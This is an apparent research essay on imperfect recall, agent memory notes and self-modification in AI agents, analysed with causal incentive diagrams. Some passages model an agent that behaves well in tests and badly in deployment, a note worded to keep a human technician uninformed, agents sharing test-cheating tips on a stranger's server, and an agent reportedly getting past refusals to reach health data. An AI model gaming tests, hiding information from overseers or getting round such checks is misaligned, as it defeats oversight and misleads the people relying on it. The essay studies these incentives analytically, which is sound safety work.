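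*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical case. A company runs copies of a recommendation system on many phones, and the copies cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns little about what else they might like. If each copy chooses at random instead, the company can compare the results.

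### When no equilibrium exists

A single agent always has a best policy. The usual solution for a game with several agents is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Fox and colleagues show that either kind of imperfect recall can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

One example is a version of matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from her if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers it, and he loses if his two choices disagree.

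In equilibrium, Alice cannot always play the same side, because Bob would exploit it. She must therefore be indifferent between heads and tails, so Bob must be as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. If he chooses heads with probability p in advance and q on the day, this requires pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so p + q = 1. His choices then disagree at least half the time, and he loses at least 0.5 on average. But whatever Alice's probabilities are, either always playing heads or always playing tails would lose him nothing on average. He would therefore do better by changing his policy, so there is no equilibrium.

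An equilibrium does exist in mixed policies. Bob tosses one coin before the game and uses the result for both choices. In the mechanised graph, the coin toss is an extra node with arrows into both decisions. An agent that works in separate sessions could get the same effect by storing a random number for later sessions to read. The number is useful, even though it contains no information about the world, because it coordinates the sessions without making them predictable to an opponent.

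### When forgetting pays

Memory can also be harmful when other agents are involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers Alice a free trial before she hands over her money. If the bot cannot tell the trial from the real investment, it behaves well in both, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice can then trust it, and both gain. If the bot remembers that the trial is over, it will take her money. Alice expects this, so she doesn't invest, and both are worse off.

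In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study agents that can choose to forget. They add a hypothetical pill to an ordinary game. A player who takes it permanently loses specified information but remembers taking the pill. The other players see the player take it.

In one of their examples, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same each day, and the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Customers foresee this, so only the 40% willing to pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day. They pay 0.9 each over the two days. Another 30% buy only on the second day, for 0.3, so the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 per customer. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer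 charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days, because customers no longer have a reason to put off buying.

Forgetting helps here because it stops the shopkeeper from using the first sale against the customer, who would otherwise expect this. The customer must know that the shopkeeper will forget, or they will be as cautious as if the shopkeeper remembered.

An agent sometimes benefits from forgetting only if others forget too. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that kills business owners who offer too little protection money, to frighten the others. If only one owner forgets the gang's history, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still has a reason to frighten everyone else. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees it, a reputation for violence becomes useless, and there is an equilibrium in which the gang accepts low offers.

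Software can make forgetting more credible than a person can. Schlegel and Sun suggest running an AI agent in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and lets outsiders verify what code is running. A buyer's agent could then inspect a secret and delete it if the buyer decided not to pay. They acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware. Their examples are small games with assumed payoffs, which show that forgetting can be beneficial but not how often it would be.

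A third party may want an agent to forget even when the agent would rather remember. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) models a developer who tests an agent in simulations that the agent cannot distinguish from real use. In a version adapted from one of the paper's examples, the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. In real use, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well.

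Without memory, the agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 2.4. The probability that it reaches real use and behaves badly there is about 22%. If the agent can keep a note containing only a count of its earlier decisions, it behaves well twice and badly the third time, when it knows that the tests must be over. Its expected payoff then rises to about 6.8, and the probability of bad behaviour in real use rises to 64%.

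### Does the driver choose for one junction or for both?

The driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that she may want to abandon this plan when she reaches a junction, even though she was certain to reach one and so has learned nothing new.

Over many trips, a driver who follows the plan reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first. On arriving at a junction, she therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. Suppose she believes she can now choose a new probability q of continuing, both here and at any later junction. Her expected payoff is

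(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q)

At q = 2/3 this is 1.6, but at q = 1/3 it is 1.8, so she would like to change the plan. The only plan that this reasoning would not lead her to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth just 1.19 at the start of the trip.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver controls only what she does at her current junction and must take her behaviour at the other as given. If she continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, continuing and exiting at the current one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

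Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that this assumption is plausible but not that it is the only plausible one. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so they ask why she should not treat a change of action now as evidence about what she will do there. They conclude that the standard model does not determine what the driver can control, and that more than one analysis is reasonable.

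Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the 2/3 plan is also stable for a driver who takes this evidence fully into account. She assumes that any change to her plan applies at both junctions, including one she may already have passed. She also assigns probabilities to whole trips, without counting a trip twice because it passes two junctions. Her expected payoff from q is then 4q − 3q², the same as before she set out, so she chooses 2/3. She gets 4/9 if she instead assumes that her choice affects the current junction and any later one, but not one she has already passed.

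For sessions that share weights, the answer depends on who is choosing. A developer who trains the model sets the shared rule ρ and so changes every session at once, which makes the driver's plan before the trip the relevant calculation. A session that acts without storing anything determines only its own action, D1 or D2. If it reasons its way to an unusual action, another session with the same context may well do the same, but the first session does not cause the second to do so. Analysts should therefore say whether a reported incentive applies to the shared rule or to a single decision.

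Sharing weights can also lower the payoff. Suppose two different models handle the two junctions in a random order, and one always continues while the other always exits. Half the time the first to act exits, for a payoff of 0, and half the time the second does, for a payoff of 4. The average is 2, which is better than the 4/3 available to two copies of one model. A developer with two models can achieve this outcome but a single driver cannot, so Piccione and Rubinstein mention it as an objection to treating the driver as two independent agents.

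The dispute matters in practice if a session can rewrite the rule that later sessions will follow. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a program chooses the driver's action at each junction and then lets her replace it with one that continues with some other fixed probability. If she expects to have kept the original program at any earlier junction, she calculates that she gains by lowering the probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3. But if she reasons this way every time, she switches at the first junction, and her average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. An agent that can edit its own rule may thus have a reason to make an edit that leaves it worse off over the whole run, even though its goal never changes. A note recording which junction the driver had reached would remove the problem.

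### Finding the best policy

The driver's problem takes one line of algebra to solve, but larger problems of this kind are hard. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper explains that an agent's expected utility is a polynomial in its action probabilities. When the same probability applies several times in one run, it appears as a higher power, as p² does for the driver. The best policy is at the highest point of this polynomial, which may have many separate peaks.

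With perfect recall, a single agent's best policy can be found in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Without it, the problem is NP-hard, even for an agent that is forgetful but not absent-minded, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Berker and colleagues consider adding a little memory, which lets the agent draw a limited number of new distinctions between situations it currently confuses. Choosing the most valuable distinctions is also NP-hard, even if the best payoff for any set of distinctions could be looked up instantly.

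A weaker standard, which Aumann and colleagues apply to the driver, requires only that the agent cannot do better by changing its action on a single occasion. The best policy always meets this standard, but much worse policies may meet it too. In one example from the 2023 paper, the best policy is worth 1.25 and another policy that meets the standard is worth 0.

Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper compares methods on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on 28% of them. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, reached a policy that meets the weaker standard on 90%. The faster methods found the best answer wherever the published comparison includes a known one, but the paper also constructs a problem on which they all end up with an arbitrarily bad policy. An instrumental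 control incentive is defined by what happens under optimal policies, so an analyst studying a large system of sessions cannot establish one with a calculation that finds only a local peak.

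## Writing to inform a later decision that has the same goal

In the two-module example, the goal in both sessions is the right repair, and session 1 can affect the repair only through what session 2 reads. A result that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use for such graphs therefore applies. If every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues work out the reasoning behind this result for diagrams with one decision.

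### Why the only gain is information

To apply their analysis, take the repair R as the single decision and treat session 1's writing as an intervention on the stored note M. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues find only two reasons why an agent could gain from an intervention on M:

- Direct control. A path leads from M to utility without passing through R.
- Information. The path from M to utility passes through R, and a separate route makes M evidence about which action will succeed.

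The example has no path of the first kind. It has both parts of the second:

M → R → U

M ← W ← F → U

The lower route carries evidence but not influence, because it runs backwards along two arrows.

If the analyst removes the link from F to W, session 1 writes the note without knowing the fault. Session 2 can then learn nothing useful from the note, so at least one of its optimal rules ignores it. This means the analyst can also delete the link from M to R without lowering the best expected utility. No path then leads from M to U, so changing the note cannot affect U. An incentive that works only through R therefore depends on the note being evidence about the fault.

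Everitt, Ortega and colleagues also distinguish forcing a variable to take one value from changing how it depends on other variables. In their fitness example, making the step count more accurate can be very valuable, but forcing it to a fixed number has no value, because a number that never varies is not evidence of physical activity. Similarly, session 1 gains nothing by writing "A" in the note regardless of the fault.

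Session 1 would have direct control if it could move the defective part from module A to module B before it stopped. Session 2 could then always repair B and succeed without a note. The gain would be the same as from a truthful note, but session 1 would have achieved it by changing the machine to suit session 2's habit. The basic example excludes this because no arrow leads from W to the fault.

### What the note is worth

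For each text m that the note might contain, an optimal session 2 repairs whichever module is more likely to be faulty. Write P(m, A) for the probability that the note reads m and module A is faulty, and P(m, B) likewise for module B. Expected utility is then the sum, over all possible texts, of the larger of the two:

V = Σ max{P(m, A), P(m, B)}

Without a note, V = 0.6. With a truthful note, V = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the note's value is again 0.4.

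The wording of the note affects this sum only through its relation to the fault. The table below gives the results for notes of different accuracy, assuming that accuracy is the same whichever module is faulty and that the optimal reader knows how accurate the note is. The last column is for a literal reader, which always repairs the module the note names.

| Note names the faulty module | Optimal reader's rule | Optimal reader's expected utility | Value of the note to the optimal reader | Literal reader's expected utility |
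|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Repair the named module | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | Repair the named module | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 55% of the time | Ignore the note and repair B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10% of the time | Repair the other module | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Never | Repair the other module | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A note that is always wrong is as useful to the optimal reader as one that is always right. A note that is right 55% of the time does not help that reader, because although it is evidence about the fault, it is too weak to make repairing A the better choice. The incentive is therefore to provide information that improves a decision, not information in general.

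Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) analyse nearly the same diagram in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. An earlier decision observes a fair coin, and a later decision observes only the earlier one and must match the coin. Seeing the earlier decision raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. They had to construct this case by hand because the existing graph tests could not determine whether the observation had value. The test by van Merwijk and colleagues requires a soluble diagram and does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. Carey, Lee and Evans also prove that, in a wide class of diagrams, every observation is valuable under some choice of probabilities. They leave open whether any known test identifies every worthless observation in insoluble diagrams.

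Remembering a decision can also have no value if the agent can fix the decision in advance, as with the plans that Berker and colleagues consider. For instance, if two sessions only have to use the same file name, neither needs a record. But a language model that picks the name by sampling has not fixed it in advance, so its later sessions need a record of it.

### What the result assumes

Applied to notes, the result rests on three premises:

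- The writer and the reader have the same utility function.
- The reader responds optimally to what it reads.
- The note affects utility only through the reader's decision.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues set similar conditions for an agent that learns what its user wants from data the user provides. The data must have no direct effect on the environment or on reward, so they can affect reward only through the agent's own actions. The data must also contain no information about how the environment will change. The agent's only reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative about what the user wants. Without the second condition, the agent might want the data to be informative about something else. A note can likewise contain information beyond the writer's report of the fault, so an analyst who finds an informational incentive should ask what the information is about.

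The first premise is plausible when both sessions run on the same weights with the same task. It can fail if a user gives different instructions to session 2. Session 1 might then gain by hiding the fault or misreporting it.

### A reader that follows the text too literally

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes perfect rationality, which is almost always unrealistic. Suppose session 1 does not know which module is faulty but has run a test that is right 55% of the time. If session 2 is an optimal reader, it will repair B whatever the result, so recording the result makes no difference. But if it takes the note literally, it will repair whichever module the test indicated and succeed only 55% of the time. Session 1 then does better to omit the result and always write "B", which raises expected utility to 0.6.

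The two sessions still share a goal, but session 1 now gains by writing the same note whatever the test shows. It uses the note to steer the repair, so the note contains no information about the test. This is a drawback if session 2 later finds evidence of its own, because a better reader could have combined that evidence with the test result if the note had included it.

Language-model agents often follow stored text closely. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines agents that retrieve records of past tasks as examples to follow. An error in a retrieved record can affect the current task, and if the agent then stores its new attempt, the error can spread to later tasks. In tests, an agent called AgentDriver performed worse when its memory stored its own attempts than when it stored correct solutions in their place, and this was true for every method of adding records.

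Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that some forms of memory make an agent perform worse than having none. With the model Llama-4-Scout, a basic agent completed 29.3% of new tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, while an agent using ExpeL, a method that stores rules drawn from earlier tasks, completed 7.2%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the basic agent completed 70.4% and the ExpeL agent 88.0%. The value of a memory method therefore depends heavily on the model that uses it.

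Another of their comparisons bears more directly on the premise. Different agents could retrieve records of past tasks, rules inferred from those records, or both. An optimal reader that saw everything could not do worse with both than with either alone, since it could ignore whichever was less useful. But Llama-4-Scout did worse with both on all three sets of tasks. On simulated science experiments, it scored 7.2% with both, 20.0% with only records and 18.9% with only rules. Poor reading may not fully explain this, because the agents could retrieve only a limited amount and the rules may have displaced useful records. Gemma-4-31B-it, which did best of the three models without memory, scored higher with both than with either alone on two of the three sets.

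A faulty rule may also return after it is deleted. The agent stores records of actions the rule influenced, and may later infer the same rule from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, but these don't show that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

### A note that someone else reads

The third premise fails if a user or another program reads the note and acts on it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers prove correct. People read the answers, so an answer can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The path answer → world → reward gives the system an incentive for direct control, even though its designers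 wanted only accurate predictions.

The same can happen with the repair note. Suppose a technician also reads it and takes over the job whenever it reports a fault in module A, which leaves the agent with a utility of 0. This adds a path M → technician → U that bypasses session 2. A plain, truthful note now has an expected utility of 0.6, because A is faulty in 40% of cases. If session 1 could word the note so that session 2 understood it and the technician did not, expected utility would return to 1.

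The agent in this case still wants to inform its later self, but it also wants to keep the technician uninformed. An analyst who left the technician out of the diagram would find only the first incentive, which is harmless. The analyst therefore needs to know which people and automatic scanning programs can open the file.

### Choosing what to keep

Limited storage breaks none of the three premises, but it forces the writer to rank what it knows. Suppose session 1 also knows which of two spare parts fits the machine, and the usual part fits 90% of the time. If choosing the right part adds 1 to utility, knowing which part fits raises expected utility by 0.1, and a note with room for one fact should name the faulty module. If choosing the right part adds 10, that knowledge raises expected utility by 1, and the note should name the part, even though there is less uncertainty about the part than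 about the module.

Facts that do not affect utility have no value in this ranking. If utility counts only successful repairs, a user's request that the agent ask before replacing anything is worth nothing to the reader, and a writer short of space would drop it first. The agent would then inform its later self as the result predicts, but lose a request the user cares about.

A short message can also make the reader's other observations valuable. Carey, Lee and Evans use this in their proof. An earlier decision observes one of two random bits and which one it is, but can send only a one-bit message. The later decision must report the value of one of the bits and say which bit it is. The message has room for the value or the identity but not both, so the later decision benefits from directly observing which bit the earlier one saw. A longer message might make that observation unnecessary.

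Agents face a similar choice between keeping full records and keeping short rules. A rule is easier to retrieve and use, but the writer must judge in advance which details will matter. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose keeping the records and their outcomes, composing guidance for each new task when needed, and discarding the guidance afterwards. In seven of nine combinations of model and task set, this approach had the highest success rate of the eight methods they compared. They acknowledge that errors can still return through the records.

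### Unwanted ways of getting information

The result restricts why an agent would influence a variable, but not how. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that an agent with a purely informational incentive might forcefully interrogate a user to learn the user's preferences. They also describe an agent that might alter its own reward function because the user's reaction would be informative.

Storage raises the same problem. If storage loses one note in ten, the agent's expected utility is 0.96. A second copy that fails independently reduces the chance of losing the note to one in a hundred and raises expected utility to 0.996. The gain is the same whether the second copy is in the agent's own directory or on a stranger's server, so the agent has no reason to prefer its own directory unless its utility function counts the harm to the stranger.

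In 2026, OpenAI's agents stored notes in a German wiki on a stranger's server to share tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was running on them, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit and that the agents left each other answers to finish in time. SiliconANGLE reports that backup pages appeared when a moderator began deleting the pages. Helping other agents finish sooner fits an informational incentive, though the messages do not establish what utility function, if any, the agents shared.

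An agent may also seek information that the analyst assumed it could not get. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues compare this to a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian prime minister said that the agent had found a way around repeated refusals. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have had to bypass anything. On either account, a diagram with no link from that data to the agent would have been wrong about what the agent could observe.

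## Which writes count as self-modification

In the two-module example, the note changes the information session 2 has about the fault but not how it decides. Other writes are harder to classify. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either committed the change or declared that it had finished. Stroganov calls this self-modification, although only the prompt's text changed, not the weights. Whether the label is right depends on what counts as the agent.

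### Actions that name the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts its formal model with an agent that cannot modify itself. At each step t, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps every possible history to a next action.

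To allow policy modification, they split each action into two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, p_{t+1})

The first part, ǎ_t, affects the world. The second part, p_{t+1}, is the name of a policy. A fixed function ι turns this name into the policy π_{t+1}, which chooses the next action. For example, the names could be computer programs and ι the interpreter that runs them. An agent that names its current policy again does not modify itself.

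The model uses names because an action cannot contain the policy itself. A policy specifies an action for every history, and histories contain earlier actions, so there are always more policies than actions. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot switch to them.

In the model of utility modification, the second part of the action is a utility function, u_{t+1}, and the next policy is optimal for that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. Instead of a move, it submits a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Altering the chessboard program to report a win would change the agent's percepts, and they do not count that as self-modification.

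In both models the agent can make any available modification at any step. Which modifications it makes, if any, depends on how it evaluates the future.

In the two-module example, writing a plain note belongs to the first part of session 1's action. Session 1 would use the second part to replace session 2's decision rule, for instance with one that repairs the module not named in the note.

### One fixed map from histories to actions

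Q-learning is a learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state and updates the estimate after each reward. Its preferred actions change as it learns, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues say that it does not modify its policy in their sense, because it follows a single policy from histories to actions throughout.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. It initially estimates that each is worth 0 points, and it presses left when the estimates are tied. Pressing left loses a point, so its estimate for left falls below 0 and it presses right next. Its preferred button has changed, but its algorithm already implied, before the first press, that it would press right after losing a point on the left.

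By this standard, an ordinary memory note is an input, because session 1 determines only which text session 2 reads. The frozen weights determine how session 2 would respond to each text it might read.

However, the argument proves too much, because it also applies to the policy-modification model. The history contains every name the agent has chosen, so one can define a single map that looks up the latest name, applies ι, and returns the action that the resulting policy gives. This map never changes, however often the agent switches policies. The argument would also apply to the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites its own source code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues count such a rewrite as self-modification, because they identify the policy with the current source code, not with the code and its interpreter together.

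One can also argue the opposite. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that any agent can be viewed as switching among a set of simpler behaviours, with its history determining the switches. On that view, the Q-learner changes its behaviour whenever its preferred button changes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that whether a system adapts depends on what the observer counts as a change. The same policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a different output for the same input counts.

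### The agent as a model plus its files

The opposing view starts from a larger agent. Let f be the function that the weights compute, s the text of an instruction file, and x the task. The model's response is f(s, x), in which s is one of two inputs. But one can also define a function of the task alone:

g_s(x) = f(s, x)

If the agent edits the file from s to s′, the function f stays the same, but the map from tasks to actions changes from g_s to g_s′. If the agent is the model together with its instruction file, the edit changes its policy.

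Recent surveys tend to draw the boundary this widely. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It defines self-improvement as any update to these parts that the agent itself brings about and commits. *NLPG* (2026) goes further in its terminology. Its system stores instructions, retrieves some for each model call, and appends them to an otherwise unchanged prompt. The paper calls the stored instructions the "policy", although by the fixed-map argument they are inputs.

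*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower category, self-evolution, with three conditions. Some signal of success must guide the changes, the changes must persist across sessions, and the agent must decide when and what to change without approval at each step. A memory that stores every interaction fails the first condition, while one from which the agent extracts rules meets it. These conditions suit a study of security, but they concern how a change comes about, and an incentive diagram needs a classification based on what the write affects. Under these conditions, two systems could store the same sentence in the same file, and only one might count as self-evolving.

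### A file that works as a constitution

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent agent into five layers:

| Layer | Contents | How easily people can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The original weights and general abilities | Only through behaviour |
| Post-training alignment | Trained defaults, including when to refuse | Only through behaviour |
| Self-narrative | Character files and role prompts | Easily |
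| Memory | Stored experiences and how the agent retrieves them | Partly |
| Weight-level adaptation | Changes to the weights that the agent's own behaviour helps to cause | Hardly at all |

Tallam argues that an agent's self-narrative can work as a constitution. If a scaffold loads a self-description from a file into every interaction, and the description directly shapes the agent's behaviour, editing the file can change that behaviour immediately, whereas people can declare that they will be different without becoming different. An agent that can edit the file can then partly choose what kind of agent will act later.

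The reply is that the same weights still interpret the new text, and Tallam provides much of the support for this. Tallam distinguishes changing the self-narrative, which alters an instruction, from changing the weights, which alters whatever interprets instructions. Tallam adds that post-training often has more influence than a self-edit, so a simple written instruction does not usually override deeply trained safety behaviour.

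Stroganov's results fit this reply. Both Claude models declared that they had finished editing in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs and once continued for 101 rounds. Stopping time was strongly associated with the model rather than with the goal in its instructions. This difference between models remained even though the prompts could change freely, which is evidence that the weights matter, but it does not show that the edited prompts had little effect.

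Tallam's layers do not cover all writes, because none includes tools or scaffold code. They also separate the results of pretraining, post-training and later adaptation, although the same weights can hold all three. This separation helps in deciding who is responsible for a change, but an edit to the weights changes the interpreter regardless of the layer it is assigned to.

### What is held fixed

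Both sides can agree on every fact about an edit and still disagree about whether it is self-modification. They differ over which part of the system to treat as the rule and which part to treat as material for the rule to work on:

| What one treats as the rule | Writes that count as self-modification |
|---|---|
| The hardware that runs all the software | None, as long as the hardware stays the same |
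| The weights | Changes to the weights |
| The weights and scaffold code | Changes to either |
| The weights, scaffold code and instruction file | Changes to any of the three |
| Everything the system stores between sessions | Every write that lasts beyond its session |

The distinction between writing text and changing weights is not always clear. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, for a block like those in language models, a particular change to the weights can replace some of the context in a prompt without changing the block's output. The change is a rank-one update, meaning that the matrix added to the weights is built from one pair of vectors. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to more realistic blocks. They tested it on simple regression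 tasks, not on large language models.

One could therefore describe a note as a small edit to the weights, although the computer never performs this edit. The equivalent update depends on the context, so the note has no effect on a session that does not load it. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an actual weight edit of similar form. Its agent made a rank-one change to part of one layer of its own network, tested the network with and without the change, and kept the change. That edit applies to every later input, whatever text the agent reads.

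### A test for inputs and rules

In practice, a write counts as self-modification if it changes the decision rule itself, rather than a variable that the rule conditions on. The analyst must therefore first state what the rule is. For most current products, a good default is to treat the weights and scaffold code as the rule, and the stored text, user messages and tool results as its inputs, because developers usually fix the weights and scaffold before a session begins, while the text varies from session to session.

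One can run the test as a real or imagined experiment by giving the later session exactly the inputs it would have received if the write had never happened. If the probabilities of its actions still differ from what they would have been without the write, the write changed the rule. Otherwise, it changed only an input.

In the two-module example, session 1 writes "A" in a note. If the note is then changed to "B", session 2 repairs module B, just as it would have if session 1 had written "B". The write therefore changed an input. This test requires restoring every input. Tallam restored an agent's old self-description and found that its behaviour did not fully return, but the agent still had memories from the intervening period, so the result does not show that its rule had changed.

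*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to express the test in a mechanised graph. The graph's object-level variables are ordinary variables, such as the note and the repair, and its mechanism variables, such as decision rules, govern them. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on an icy floor, which can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. Going right finds the cheese with probability

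0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the ice changed so that the mouse ended up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, going right would succeed 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that learned of the change would start going left. The causal model represents this dependence as an arrow between two mechanisms, from the ice's behavior to the mouse's decision rule. A single unexpected slip after the mouse has settled on its rule changes an object-level variable but not the rule.

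Their mechanised graphs allow arrows between object-level variables, between mechanisms, and from each mechanism to its own variable. They do not allow an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The two kinds of write therefore look different:

- Changing an input: W → M → R
- Changing the rule: W → ρR

The first chain is an ordinary part of the diagram. The second arrow breaks the restriction, so if an analyst needs it, the write counts as self-modification and the usual analysis no longer applies without changes.

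To restore the analysis, the analyst can add a node for whatever the agent edited, such as the current version of its code, and treat the program that runs the code as the new rule. The code is then an input to that rule, so the analyst can test for an incentive on the code just as for an incentive on a note. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a similar device when they give each time step its own version of the reward function.

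Whether a write counts as self-modification depends on which variables the graph includes, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. A designer draws a blueprint, which determines how a thermometer is built and so whether its readings are correct. If the graph includes the blueprint, the blueprint is the decision, and the thermometer's mechanism is the way builders interpret blueprints. If the graph omits the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. An instruction file is like the blueprint. If the graph includes the file, the weights and scaffold interpret it, and an edit changes a variable. If the graph omits the file, the same edit appears as a change in the later decision's rule.

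Learning systems raise the same issue. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues diagram an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They begin with arrows from the first choice and its reward to the rule for the second choice, then combine the two rounds to get a graph that obeys their restriction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues would treat the first reward as an input to one unchanging policy. The accounts are compatible because the history can be represented either as part of the second decision's rule or as an input to that decision.

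*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The objection also applies to the test for writes, which gives a definite answer only after the analyst has chosen a rule and its inputs.

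A system's behaviour can also change while its rule stays the same. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained network with frozen weights is usually not an agent by their definition, because it would have to be retrained to adapt. But in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that language models can learn some things from the prompt. If session 2 reads in a note that someone has swapped the labels on the two modules, it may repair the one labelled B when the fault report names A. It has then used new input to adapt to a change in the world, under the same rule as before.

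### The test applied to six kinds of write

The table uses the default, in which the rule consists of the weights and scaffold code:

| Write | What it changes | What would alter the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | An input to later steps of the task | Drawing all the steps as one decision, which absorbs the text |
| Persistent memory | An input to sessions that retrieve it | Treating memory as part of the agent |
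| Instruction file | An input to every session | Treating the file as part of the agent |
| Tool | The effect of a later tool call; its description is an input | Having the scaffold run the tool automatically |
| Scaffold code | The rule | Treating only the weights as the rule |
| Weights | The rule | Treating the weights as data for a fixed program |

The row for scaffold code covers a wide range of edits. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that modify their own runtime components. The agents' prompt calls for one focused change to behaviour and forbids changes to the tests, the evaluation system and the logic that controls modification. Under the default, the permitted edits change the rule. The prohibition is only text in the prompt, so it is an input unless another program enforces it.

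Tools need two entries because their code and their description affect the agent differently. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between text that influences the model through its context window and code that the system executes. By their criterion, an example of how to use a tool counts as text, while the function it describes counts as code. A Hermes skill with both a written procedure and a script therefore needs two nodes.

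An agent can write the same content as a change to an input or as a change to the rule. Suppose it wants its later sessions to run the tests before saving any change to a program. If it writes this as an instruction, it changes an input, and a later session reads the instruction but may still skip the tests. If it adds a check to the scaffold that blocks saving until the tests have run, it changes the rule, and a later session cannot skip them.

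### Hard cases

A note reading "always do X" seems to replace a rule, since a reader who follows it ignores everything else. Suppose that session 2 can also see a warning light, which indicates the faulty module correctly 80% of the time. Without a note, its best policy is to follow the light, for an expected utility of 0.8. If session 1 writes "always repair module A" and session 2 complies, expected utility falls to 0.4, because module A is the faulty one only 40% of the time. The result is the same as if session 1 had replaced the rule with one that always repairs A.

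Under the default, this note is still an input. If someone deletes it, session 2 follows the light again. But if we look only at how session 2 responds to the light, the note has replaced one rule with another. Both descriptions are accurate, and the analyst should choose between them according to the question. The diagram needs a node for the note if the analyst wants to know why session 1 wrote it or what would happen if a user deleted it. Treating the note as part of the rule is simpler for predicting how the agent will respond to warning lights while the note is in place.

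The distinction matters most when session 2 has reason to disobey the note. It might notice smoke coming from module B, and the same weights that led it to follow the note might now lead it to disregard it. If a scaffold always sends the command to repair A, session 2 can't make that choice. A write classified as an input can still have a large or harmful effect, but the later decision can also depend on other things the agent observes.

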